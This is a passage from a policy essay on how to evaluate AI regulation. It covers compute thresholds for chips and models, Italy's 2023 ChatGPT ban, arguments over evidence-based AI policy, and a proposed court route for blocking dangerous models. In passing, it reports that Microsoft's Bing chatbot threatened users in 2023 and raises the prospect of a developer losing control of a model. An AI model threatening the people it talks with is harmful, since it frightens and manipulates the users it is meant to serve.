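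In January 2026, the department published new limits under which it would consider licences case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and had slow enough memory. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, but it had been on sale since 2024, so AMD could not have designed it to fit the new limits. Officials may have set the limits with existing products in mind. A product just below a limit is therefore a sign of avoidance only if the limit was set before the product was designed.

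### Whether training computation is still a good score

Avoidance would be much harder to see in AI models than in chips. Many developers don't publish how much computation they used, and outside estimates are too rough to tell a model at 0.9 × 10^25 operations from one at 1.1 × 10^25. European developers of general-purpose models have to document how much they used even if they are below the cutoff, and the AI Office can ask for the figure. The Office could look for models bunched just below the cutoff, though it would have few models to work with. California and New York count later fine-tuning towards the total, which blocks one way of staying under the limit.

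DeepSeek's V3 shows a larger problem. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations for each active parameter (a number the model uses to process a given piece of text) and each token of training text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the computation set as the European cutoff, yet V3 did better on many tests than the original GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2022. This shows that a fixed amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. If methods improve threefold annually, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a model that needed 10^25 operations in 2023 would need only about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. V3 is not evidence that DeepSeek was avoiding European law, because the company had few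 advanced chips and good reasons to limit its use of computation.

Training computation still separates most leading models from most small ones, and companies can calculate it before training starts. But as methods improve, a fixed cutoff covers more models that are no longer near the frontier and misses models that use less computation but would once have been near the frontier.

The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is among the experts who support a revision. In February 2026, a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI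 Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April the Commission had not committed to a change.

If the Commission raised the cutoff to 10^26, the duties would end on a known date for models between the old and new cutoffs but continue for larger ones. Evaluators could then compare the two groups to see whether developers of the smaller models cut back on testing or security, which would show how much of that work they had been doing because of the law.

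California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which models and companies are covered. A threshold based on tests of a model's hacking ability might track danger better than one based on computation, but it would be harder for outsiders to verify.

### Italy's sudden ban

Economists have sometimes learned more from an unexpected order than from a published rule. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an immediate ban on ChatGPT's processing of Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after making changes.

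David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the ban to study programmers. They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Italy:

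effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days after the block and then recovered. Searches for ways to get around the block increased, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

The surprise helped because programmers couldn't prepare. With six months' notice, they might have finished urgent work early or found another tool, and output before the ban would have been an unfair comparison. The authority also acted on privacy complaints, which are unlikely to coincide with a sudden change in how much code Italians write, so evaluators could be fairly sure there was little confounding even without a rule fixed in advance.

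The result is less certain than the design suggests. Kreitmeir and Raschky later studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

Neither study measured what the authority wanted to achieve. The ban may have protected some people's data or kept some children away from harmful answers, but GitHub has no record of either. A four-week block in one country would also be far too short to affect the rate of rare disasters. Because the authority had published no standard for when it would ban a chatbot, nobody could predict which company's chatbot it would ban next.

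### Acting before the evidence arrives

If evidence about rare disasters will take decades to collect, governments have to decide what to do in the meantime. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He had also asked a group of experts for advice, which they gave in June 2025.

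*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make it harder to get any, because companies are left to decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. The paper also points out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

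They distinguish between substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, and process rules, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. They argue that ignorance about a danger, which can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, is a reason to pass a process rule, because process rules are how regulators find out more. They accept that computation is often a poor measure of danger, but regard this as a bigger problem for bans than for reporting duties.

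The experts who advised Newsom disagreed with this less than one might expect. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, had also led an earlier article that Casper and colleagues criticise for vague proposals and its authors' undisclosed industry ties. But the California report counts modelling, simulation and history as evidence, along with harm that has already happened, and recommends policies that generate more evidence. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the report, is mostly a process rule.

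A small calculation supports Casper and colleagues. Suppose safeguards for one model cost $10 million and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 billion. They are worth having if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1 percent. If 30 models come out and none causes a catastrophe, the chance per model could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5 percent

at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. Evaluators would need about 300 models without a catastrophe to rule out a chance above 1 percent. A government that waited for proof of danger would therefore be waiting for the catastrophe itself.

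But the same numbers are also a problem for supporters of strict rules, because a government could justify almost any restriction on the grounds that nobody can rule out a 1 percent chance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are no past data to check estimates of such risks against, and that policymakers shouldn't act on speculative estimates.

If-then commitments, or tripwires, would settle in advance what evidence is enough to require action. The Transformer article describes three ways to set them: companies could adopt them voluntarily, governments could require companies to write and follow their own, or governments could write them. The article favours the second option because companies under competitive pressure will ignore promises that nobody enforces, and officials don't yet know enough to write good tripwires. It also warns that if legislators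 start work only after a model crosses a tripwire, a law could take another two years.

California has more or less adopted this second option. Evaluators can check whether each company did what it said it would, but they can't easily compare companies, because each can define danger differently. A single threshold set in law would allow comparisons, but if officials chose it badly, every company would be following the same bad rule.

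### Asking a court to block a model

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would leave its most drastic measure, blocking a model, to case-by-case judgement. The government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

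A court would leave a better record than a company's executives usually do, because both sides would have to submit evidence and the judge would normally give reasons in writing. But the record would cover only the cases the government chose to bring. If officials decided not to go to court over a dangerous model, perhaps because its developer was an important supplier, there might be no record.

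Evaluators would also see the results of only one kind of mistake. A disaster would reveal that a judge was wrong not to block a model, but nobody would find out that a judge had blocked a harmless one, because it would never come into use. Economists have studied bail decisions by comparing strict and lenient judges, but doing the same for AI would require hundreds of cases.

The word "imminent" could cause the same delay as the capital trigger in banking. By the time the government can prove that a catastrophe is close, a developer may already have released the model or lost control of it. Congress could reduce both problems by naming a test result at which the government must either go to court or publish its reasons for not doing so. A judge would still decide each case on its merits, but outsiders would know which models had reached that threshold and how the government responded.
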